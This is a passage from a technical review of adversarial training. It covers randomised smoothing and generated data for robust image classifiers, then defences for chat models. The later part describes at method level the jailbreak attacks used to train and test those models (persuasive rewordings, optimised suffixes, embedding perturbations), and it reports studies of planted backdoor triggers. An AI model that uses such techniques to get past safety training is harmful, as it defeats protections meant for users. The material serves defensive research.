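Better training can widen the vote margin. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attack the averaged prediction, as in the example with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30. For each image, they draw m noise patterns and search for the single perturbation that most lowers the average probability of the correct class. They then add each of the same noise patterns to the perturbed image and train the network on the resulting m images. With m = 1 and one attack step, the procedure has the same structure as N-FGSM, but with Gaussian noise and a Euclidean budget.

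The table shows their results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and an attack budget of 1.0. Accuracy at radius zero is clean accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial, m = 1 | 64% | 59% | 53% | 45% |
| Adversarial, m = 8 | 73% | 65% | 56% | 46% |

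With one noise pattern, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 by 18 points. Using eight patterns kept the gain in certified accuracy and recovered most of the lost clean accuracy, but each attack step took eight times as much computation.

Adversarial training can also let a model use less noise. At a radius of 0.25, the best noise-only model in Salman and colleagues' comparison had 61% certified and 77% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model, with about half as much noise, had 73% and 85% respectively. They changed the number of training epochs on CIFAR-10, so the attack may not explain all of the improvement. They kept the schedule unchanged on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56% and clean accuracy fell from 67% to 65%.

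Salman and colleagues certified fewer images with ordinary adversarial training of the underlying network than when the attack took the noise into account. This was true whether or not they added noise to the finished adversarial examples. As with Yao and colleagues' crops, the training attack had to target the model that would make the predictions.

An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, with the radius divided by the square root of the number of colour values in the image. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, with 86.2% clean accuracy, but this radius guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to 2/255. On ImageNet, they certified 38.2% at a radius of 1.5, which guarantees only 1/255. These percentages are not comparable with AutoAttack results at 8/255.

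All these figures date from 2019 and are not current records. Researchers have since proposed other ways to train smoothed classifiers. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) includes two of them, a consistency loss from 2020 and SmoothMix from 2021, which aims to make the classifier's confidence more accurate. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that varies by direction, which can certify non-spherical regions. It also describes several negative results on the limits of smoothing.

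### Computation, changing answers and harder tests

A model that averages over 20 copies needs 20 times the computation for every prediction. Smoothing needs even more. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph with 100 noisy copies, and 110 seconds to certify one with 100,000. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds, so certifying the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 42 hours on one graphics processor of the same kind.

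Fewer copies make the answers less reliable. If the correct class has a true share of 55% against a single rival, a vote of 21 copies picks the wrong class about a third of the time. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can still make the model keep abstaining by pushing the leading class's share to just above one half.

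When a model's answers vary between runs, its measured robustness also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Sitawarin and colleagues report average accuracy over ten runs. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error, a 10% chance of error per attempt gives a 65% chance of at least one error in ten independent attempts. A deployed model that accepts repeated queries may therefore be less secure than its average robust accuracy suggests.

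Evaluation also takes a lot of computation. A thousand attack steps with ten draws each require 10,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 for a twenty-step PGD attack on a deterministic network. Salman and colleagues found that their attack on smoothed models was weaker than ordinary PGD when it used one noise pattern per step, and that it kept getting stronger as the number of patterns rose to 128. Before reporting robust accuracy for a random model, evaluators therefore need to increase both the number of steps and the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

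## Augmentation compared with more training data

Random augmentation reuses the same training images in altered form. Adding new images is a more direct way to keep a network from memorising its training set, and on CIFAR-10 it has raised robust accuracy much more than augmentation has. With enough new images, robust overfitting disappears, and stronger augmentation then seems to add little. Augmentation still matters where good new images are hard to get.

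### Where the images and labels come from

One source of extra training data is unlabelled photographs, like those Rice and colleagues added. An ordinary classifier assigns each photograph a class, called a pseudo-label. Adversarial training treats this label as correct, so the classifier's mistakes become wrong training labels.

Another source of training images is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over a series of denoising steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model called EDM, trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. EDM generates each image for a chosen class, so the image comes with a label. To build a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top 20% in each class. For larger sets, they kept every generated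 image.

Every training batch mixes original and generated images in a fixed ratio. With one million generated images, the best mixture had 30% originals. An epoch still contains 50,000 images, here 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so it takes no longer than an epoch without generated images.

Cropping or recolouring a photograph of a cat leaves the cat's pose, markings and most of the background intact, and the network can memorise any of these. A generated image can combine a pose, coat and background that never appear together in the training photographs. The generator can fill gaps between the examples in its own training data, but it cannot supply kinds of cat that are missing from that data.

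New images also reduce repetition. In 400 epochs of standard training, the network processes a version of each original image 400 times. When 80% of each batch is drawn from 20 million generated images, it processes each original about 80 times and the average generated image less than once.

### How many images stop the overfitting

Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images to CIFAR-10 when adversarially training a Wide ResNet-28-10. This eliminated the usual fall in robust accuracy late in training. Weight averaging still raised robust accuracy, so its benefit does not depend on preventing that fall.

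Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. Robust accuracy again means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 82.59% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 85.47% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 87.47% |
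| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 89.48% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 90.58% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | 90.89% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 91.15% |

The peak came later in training as the number of generated images grew, and the decline had disappeared by 500,000 images. All runs used weight averaging, so it cannot explain the difference between them. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, CutMix with averaging reached 57.50% on the same architecture, less than this network achieved with 100,000 generated images. The two training recipes differ, but the CutMix result is almost six points below the result with one million generated images.

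Increasing the number of images from one million to fifty million added only 1.2 points. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) also found diminishing returns across 36 image models. Ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about three points on average. However, they attacked the models with masks, colour changes and other visible alterations, and most of the models had no adversarial training, so the three-point figure does not apply to attacks at 8/255.

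### Longer training instead of early stopping

With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues also varied the length of training. They chose the best checkpoint on 1,024 validation images.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% | 84.41% | 82.18% |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% | 83.60% | 82.15% |
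| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% | 91.27% | 91.45% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% | 92.08% | 92.14% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14% | 67.10% | 92.51% | 92.61% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% | 92.58% | 92.54% |

Early stopping preserves almost ten points in the 400-epoch run without generated images. With generated images, the best and final checkpoints differ by at most 0.3 points, and longer training helps instead of hurting.

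In the 2,400-epoch run, the network trained on each original image about 480 times, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images, yet its robust accuracy did not fall. Repeating the originals is therefore not enough to cause robust overfitting. Perhaps the fresh images in every batch correct incidental patterns the network learns from the repeated ones.

Wang and colleagues noticed that robust training accuracy fell as they added generated images, and inferred that some of these images are hard to classify robustly. But a network also fits each image less closely when it sees it less often, so accuracy would fall even if the new images were no harder.

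The main drawback of using generated images is the longer training time. An epoch took 3.45 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. The run without generated images peaked after about 5 hours, while 400 epochs took 23 hours and 2,400 took 138. Generating five million images took another 11 hours on the same hardware. The largest model, a Wide ResNet-70-16 with 50 million generated images, took almost 14 days to train on eight processors and reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy.

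### Augmentation on top of generated images

To test whether stronger augmentation still helps, Wang and colleagues combined several kinds with one million generated images on the Wide ResNet-28-10:

| Augmentation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and padding-and-cropping | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
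| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |

None of the augmentations raised robust accuracy. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs with the default augmentation, so the half-point losses with CutMix and AutoAugment are probably real. The differences for Cutout and IDBH are too small to interpret.

The result fits the capacity explanation of Li and Spratling. This network no longer overfits after 400 epochs and still improves with longer training, so there is no decline for harder images to prevent, and they only use up capacity. A larger network might have spare capacity, but the experiment covers only one network and one schedule. Every run also uses flips and crops, so the experiment does not show that they are unnecessary.

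Other regularisation still had a small effect. Label smoothing that moved 0.1 of the probability away from the correct class raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%. But a larger TRADES weight no longer improved robustness. Raising it from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 0.2 points.

### What a weak generator costs

The benefit of generated images depends heavily on their quality, which researchers usually measure by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values mean a closer match. When Wang and colleagues cut EDM's denoising steps from 20 to 5, the FID rose from 1.8 to 35.5 and robust accuracy dropped from 63.35% to 57.78%, about what CutMix with weight averaging achieves without any new images. Better images can also reduce the number needed.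 An earlier model reached 63.38% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs of training with 100 million images from an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues matched that with one million images and 400 epochs.

On Tiny ImageNet, images from a generator trained only on the dataset's own 100,000 photographs in 200 classes raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Rebuffi and colleagues had achieved a similar gain with CutMix, without a generator. When Wang and colleagues switched to a generator trained on the full ImageNet, robust accuracy rose to 31.30%. Much of that increase may come from the additional real photographs used to train the generator, since Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

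On SVHN, by contrast, generated data helped more than CutMix. CutMix added only half a point to robust accuracy, while one million generated images raised it from 56.83% to 61.85%, and 50 million raised it to 64.01%.

### Leading results in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figure when a stronger attack succeeds. In April 2026, the 37 highest-ranked models on its CIFAR-10 list all used extra photographs or generated images. The best model without either had 58.09% robust accuracy, compared with 73.71% for the leader, a Wide ResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million generated images. Differences in network size and training length account for some of this gap.

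The table sets the leader beside Wang and colleagues' largest model and two newer results that are not on that list.

| Model | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Wide ResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 (transformer) | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
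| Wide ResNet-82-12 with noise and filtering | 50 million | 3,000 | 90.12% | 73.00% |

The transformer has the highest figure, although its developers measured it themselves. Wu, Song and colleagues reported it in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which gives 74.97% in one table and 74.94% in another. They reused the images that Wang and colleagues had generated, along with weight averaging and label smoothing, but dropped early stopping and tested the last checkpoint. A smaller transformer shows how much this architecture depends on the extra images. After 1,000 epochs on the original images alone, it had 56.85% accuracy under forty-step PGD, compared with 73.77% when generated images made up 90% of the data. Some of that difference is probably due to robust overfitting, because training wasn't stopped early.

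The Wide ResNet-82-12 is the only model in the table that adds a new kind of randomness. It comes from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), which adds Gaussian noise to each image and then smooths it repeatedly with an edge-preserving filter, during both training and prediction. The paper claims to improve on the leaderboard's best result because the model scores 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, but that attack is unreliable for random models. When the attack averages over the noise, accuracy is 73.00%, below Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%.

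The randomness may still help. Without noise and filtering, the same architecture had 71.41% robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher, and it used three times as many generated images. On a Wide ResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images, robust accuracy under the averaged attack was 70.9%, compared with 64.40% for Stalder and colleagues' baseline and 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' version of it. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter causes some gradient masking, so a stronger attack could shrink these gains.

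CIFAR-100 has a similar ranking. Wang and colleagues still led RobustBench's list there with 42.67%, while Wu and colleagues report 44.07% for their transformer.

On ImageNet, the highest reported accuracy under AutoAttack was just under 60% in mid-2024, with the smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. Progress there has come largely from bigger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) contrasts the gains from 50 million extra images on CIFAR-10 with the gains from large models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet. In February 2025, seven of the 24 highest-ranked models on the ImageNet leaderboard were Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L, smaller versions of them, or models built on them, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). ImageNet already has more than a million labelled photographs, so there is less need for generated images.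 The leaderboard lists architecture and extra data but not augmentation, so it cannot show how much augmentation contributed to any of these models.

### When to choose augmentation

Augmentation is the better choice when the only available generator would have to learn from the same small dataset, as on Tiny ImageNet. This problem is probably more common with specialised images than with everyday photographs. A weak generator could also produce images that do not match their labels, and checking millions of them by eye is impractical.

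Augmentation also suits limited computing time, because transforming an image takes almost no computation and a short run can still use early stopping. This argument is weaker for CIFAR-10, where researchers can reuse existing generated images. Generated images can also help small networks. RobustBench lists a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with 100 million of them at 58.50%, six points above the best ResNet-18 without extra data, DAJAT, at 52.48%.

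With half a million or more good new images, flips and padding-and-cropping are a sensible default, and spare computing time is better used for longer training or a larger network. Wang and colleagues' network still overfitted with 50,000 to 200,000 generated images, and stronger augmentation may reduce that overfitting. They tested stronger augmentation only with one million generated images, so it is worth trying with smaller sets.

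## Random variation in the adversarial training of language models

Researchers also train language models adversarially, but here the attacker wants a chat model to give a harmful answer that it should refuse. A prompt that achieves this is called a jailbreak. The usual measure is attack success, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Unlike with robust accuracy, lower is better. A model that refused everything would resist every attack, so researchers also measure usefulness on harmless requests, the counterpart of clean accuracy. Usefulness depends on whether the model answers at all and how good its answers are.

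A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can reword a request or add tokens to it, but finding a version that works requires a slow search through many candidates. Adversarial training can instead use PGD to perturb the embeddings, which is much faster, although the perturbed embeddings usually don't match any real text.

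Neither rewordings nor embedding perturbations have an agreed perturbation budget. A rewording can replace every word and keep the meaning, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Distances between embeddings can be measured, but their scale differs between models, and researchers choose different limits. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, let each token's embedding move by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05, whereas MixAT, a method that combines rewordings with embedding perturbations, uses a limit of 0.075.

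For language models, overfitting therefore has to be defined differently, as resisting the types of attack seen in training but not others. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) gives clear examples from the chat model Zephyr-7B. When the model was trained on optimised suffixes, which are strings of tokens added to the request, suffix attacks succeeded on 0% of requests and persuasive rewordings on 65%. When it was trained on persuasive rewordings, suffix attacks succeeded on 55% and rewordings on 2.5%. Unlike robust overfitting in image models, this gap can exist without a decline in robustness late in training.

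### How MixAT combines rewordings and embedding perturbations

MixAT starts from a harmful request x and trains on

x′ + δ, where x′ is a rewording of x and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Each training step works as follows:

1. With probability α, replace the harmful requests in the batch with persuasive rewordings. Another language model writes them, using strategies drawn at random from a list of 40.
2. Run PGD for ten steps on the embeddings to find the perturbation δ that makes a harmful answer most likely.
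3. Update the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness.

The default α is 0.5. The rewording is chosen at random, and the embedding perturbation is optimised. The rewordings are meant to persuade the model to comply, though, so they are not neutral paraphrases.

Dékány and colleagues tested six chat models with seven kinds of attack: unmodified harmful requests, persuasive rewordings, two methods in which a language model repeatedly revises the prompt, an automated search that evolves jailbreak texts, optimised suffixes, and jailbreaks written by people. Worst-case attack success is the share of requests for which at least one of the seven works. The table gives this figure and then the share of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, that each model answered.

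| Model | No defence | Embedding perturbations only | Rewordings only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100.0 / 98.8% | 67.5 / 50.0% | 77.5 / 94.0% | 15.0 / 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 / 99.2% | 95.0 / 68.8% | 100.0 / 85.2% | 52.5 / 55.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 / 98.0% | 82.5 / 48.4% | 70.0 / 84.4% | 25.0 / 40.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100.0 / 94.4% | 82.5 / 73.2% | 67.5 / 92.4% | 12.5 / 59.2% |
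| Qwen2.5-14B | 100.0 / 99.2% | 92.5 / 52.4% | 85.0 / 71.6% | 15.0 / 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 / 98.8% | 82.5 / 42.0% | 100.0 / 92.0% | 7.5 / 47.2% |

MixAT had the lowest worst-case attack success rate on every model. The abstract reports rates below 20%, but those for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B are above 20%. For Zephyr-7B, the paper gives 12.5% in the text but 15.0% in the main table.

Some overfitting remained. MixAT trained Zephyr-7B on persuasive rewordings but not on the three automated methods of revising or evolving prompts, and none of these attacks succeeded. Suffix attacks, also absent from training, still succeeded on 12.5% of requests to Zephyr-7B and 40% of requests to Mistral-7B.

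The main test used only 40 harmful requests, so each request changes these percentages by 2.5 points. When Dékány and colleagues repeated five of the attacks on 240 requests, MixAT's worst-case figure on Zephyr-7B rose from 0% to 6.7%. The attacks are also random, so results vary between runs. Three evaluations of the same model trained with embedding perturbations gave worst-case figures of 70%, 40% and 55%, compared with 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% for MixAT. MixAT's lead is much larger than this variation, but smaller differences between weaker defences may be due to chance.

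### Refusals and training cost

MixAT's main drawback is over-refusal. Without a defence, each of the six models answered at least 94% of the XSTest requests, but with MixAT five of them answered fewer than 60%. Four of the six refused more harmless requests with MixAT than with training on embedding perturbations alone.

This drawback may not show up in other measures of usefulness. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, no model lost much more than two points. The models also answered 85% to 97.5% of 40 simpler harmless questions. Answer quality fell more. Scores on a conversation benchmark dropped from 61.4% to 54.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 73.3% to 55.6% for Llama3-8B.

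Refusal rates also vary greatly between training runs. Three runs of MixAT on Zephyr-7B with different seeds had the same worst-case attack success rate, 12.5%, but answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the XSTest requests. A single run is therefore not enough to establish how often a method makes a model refuse.

Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT took 4 hours on two A100 processors and cost about $11, compared with 6 hours 40 minutes and about $20 for training with embedding perturbations alone. MixAT was cheaper only because it used 300 weight updates instead of 760, although each update took about 48 seconds rather than 32. Shorter training does not explain MixAT's robustness, since training with embedding perturbations alone on the same shorter schedule left the worst-case attack success rate at 75%.

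### Does variety help, or a stronger attack?

The ablations on Zephyr-7B vary the two parts of MixAT separately:

| Rewordings | Optimised embedding perturbations | Worst-case attack success | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every batch | 75.0% | 45.6% |
| Every batch | None | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Half of the batches | The other half | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Half of the batches | Every batch | 15.0% | 74.0% |
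| Every batch | Every batch | 12.5% | 93.6% |

Randomly chosen rewordings were far from sufficient alone: with every request reworded, adding the optimised perturbation lowered worst-case attack success from 77.5% to 12.5%. The perturbation was also insufficient alone, since combining it with rewordings in just a tenth of the batches lowered worst-case success from 75.0% to 22.5%.

Perturbing the reworded requests also worked better than keeping the two kinds of training separate. Dékány and colleagues compared the two approaches at nine proportions of rewordings, from 10% to 90%, and the combined approach did better at eight. The average worst-case attack success rate was 14% with combined training and 38% with separate training.

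Over-refusal seems almost entirely absent in the bottom row of the table, but this may be luck. With 90% of the batches reworded, the model answered only 53.6% of the XSTest requests.

Dékány and colleagues changed the attack in two further experiments. In the first, adding optimised suffixes to a tenth of the training examples lowered worst-case attack success from 15.0% to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25.0% to 15.0% on Llama3-8B. It also increased training time on Zephyr-7B from about 2 to 16 hours on one H200 processor. In the second, they generated all the attacks against the original model instead of updating them during training. Worst-case attack success rose to 25% on Zephyr-7B and 55% on Llama3-8B (52.5% in the paper's text). Attacks therefore need to be updated as the model changes, as in image training.

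None of these ablations isolates the effect of variety. Persuasive rewordings are more varied than the original requests but also harder to refuse, so using them changes both variety and difficulty. Dékány and colleagues did not train with one rewording strategy instead of 40 at a similar level of difficulty, which would separate the two effects. They also did not replace the optimised embedding perturbations with random ones of the same length, which would test whether optimisation is necessary.

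### Embedding-space and latent training

Most related methods add little randomness and rely on optimised perturbations. Continuous adversarial training, the embedding-only method in the comparison with MixAT, is one example. Fu and Wang explain why it can protect against changes to the text, using a simplified linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. For an attack of size ρ on M of N examples, their bound on the robust error is, up to constants,

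(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + 1

The values σ_i measure how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of these values. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training budget ε lowers the bound, even though the attack changes the inputs rather than the embeddings.

The bound also suggests avoiding very large or very small σ_i, so Fu and Wang add a deterministic penalty on their spread. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, continuous training reduced the success of suffix attacks from 84.6% to 12.6%, but the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 76.9% to 36.7%. With the penalty, attack success was 16.4% and the win rate was 65.1%. But the penalised version also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight, which could explain both differences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was lower with the penalty (29.7%)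 than without it (45.7%).

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden activations instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) add targeted perturbations, optimised to produce a particular unwanted response, to existing suffix-based and embedding-space training. Their released Llama3-8B model had a worst-case attack success rate of 40% in the MixAT tests, but the rate was 67.5% when Dékány and colleagues retrained the model with the public code.

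WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), weights each adversarial example in proportion to exp(L_i/(λ + κ)), where L_i is the example's loss, λ adapts during training and κ is fixed. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight when λ + κ is 10, and 88% when it is 1. The weighting has no random component. It gives harder examples more influence, whereas giving them less helped in image training, so conclusions from image training may not apply to language models.

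Adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered the average success rate of four types of attack from 1.25% to 0% on Zephyr-7B and from 3.1% to 1.25% on Llama3-8B, without reducing the share of simple harmless questions the models answered. Adding it to another base method on Zephyr-7B lowered average attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but also lowered the share of these questions answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising the hardest known examples gives no guarantee against very different attacks.

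Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that simple rewordings, such as a change of tense or language, succeed as attacks because training sets cover too few of the prompts a model may receive. They therefore train on diverse prompts sampled from a diffusion language model, combined with optimised embedding perturbations. They report much higher robustness than earlier methods, but this is the effect of the combination, not of random sampling alone.

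### Noise and paraphrases without an optimised attack

Random noise has uses in language models beyond robustness. NEFTune adds uniform noise to embeddings during training to improve instruction following, according to *From Noise to Diversity* (2026). The method in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise at prediction time, as randomised smoothing does for images. Noise can also weaken safety training. Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found that Gaussian noise in the activations of several models raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% (*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*).

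A model trained on noisy text can overfit to the kind of noise it was trained on. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), training a text-embedding model on character errors helped only against character errors. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected equally well against character errors and also preserved robustness to word changes. This is some evidence that varying the noise helps, but the test used random errors, not attacks that search for a harmful answer.

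Paraphrase training can generalise more widely. *reWordBench* concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses. *reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps the score of a response y close to that of its automatic paraphrase ỹ:

(score(y) − target)² + α · (score(y) − score(ỹ))²

The resulting models were also more robust to other transformations. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies the same principle to guard models, which filter harmful content, by training them to give consistent answers across paraphrases.

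*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) provides a cleaner test of paraphrase training, in robot control. It trained one model on paraphrased instructions and a control model on the original instructions, with the same recipe and number of steps. Paraphrasing an instruction lowered the control model's success rate by 32 points but changed the paraphrase-trained model's rate by +2 points (95% interval −4 to +8). A second pair of runs gave similar results. The robustness to paraphrasing therefore came from the varied wording rather than extra training, but neither model had adversarial training.

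| Method | Random part | Optimised part |
|---|---|---|
| MixAT | Rewording strategy | Embedding perturbation |
| Hu and colleagues' method | Sampled prompts | Embedding perturbation |
| Continuous adversarial training | None added | Embedding perturbation |
| Targeted latent training | None added | Hidden-activation perturbation |
| WARDEN | None added | Base method's attack and example weights |
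| Noisy-text training | Character, word or keyboard errors | None |
| NEFTune | Embedding noise | None |
| Paraphrase training | Choice of paraphrase | None |

### Random and optimised perturbations of equal size

Few studies compare random perturbations directly with optimised ones. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did so in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They perturbed hidden activations either at random or in the direction that most increased the loss, with the same size limit for both, and also included embedding-space adversarial training. They planted hidden triggers in the models before applying these methods, then measured whether further training on clean data removed the triggers.

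In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the optimised latent perturbations gave the best results where clean performance and robustness to human-written attacks were most balanced, but not at every trade-off between the two. Across these trade-offs, they improved on embedding-space training by only about 1%.

In text generation with Llama-2-7B-chat, optimised latent perturbations removed planted triggers better than embedding-space training on one dataset and worse on another. In some configurations, all three methods, including random perturbations, made the triggers more persistent. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their control does not show how much of the protection from methods such as MixAT could be achieved with random perturbations alone.
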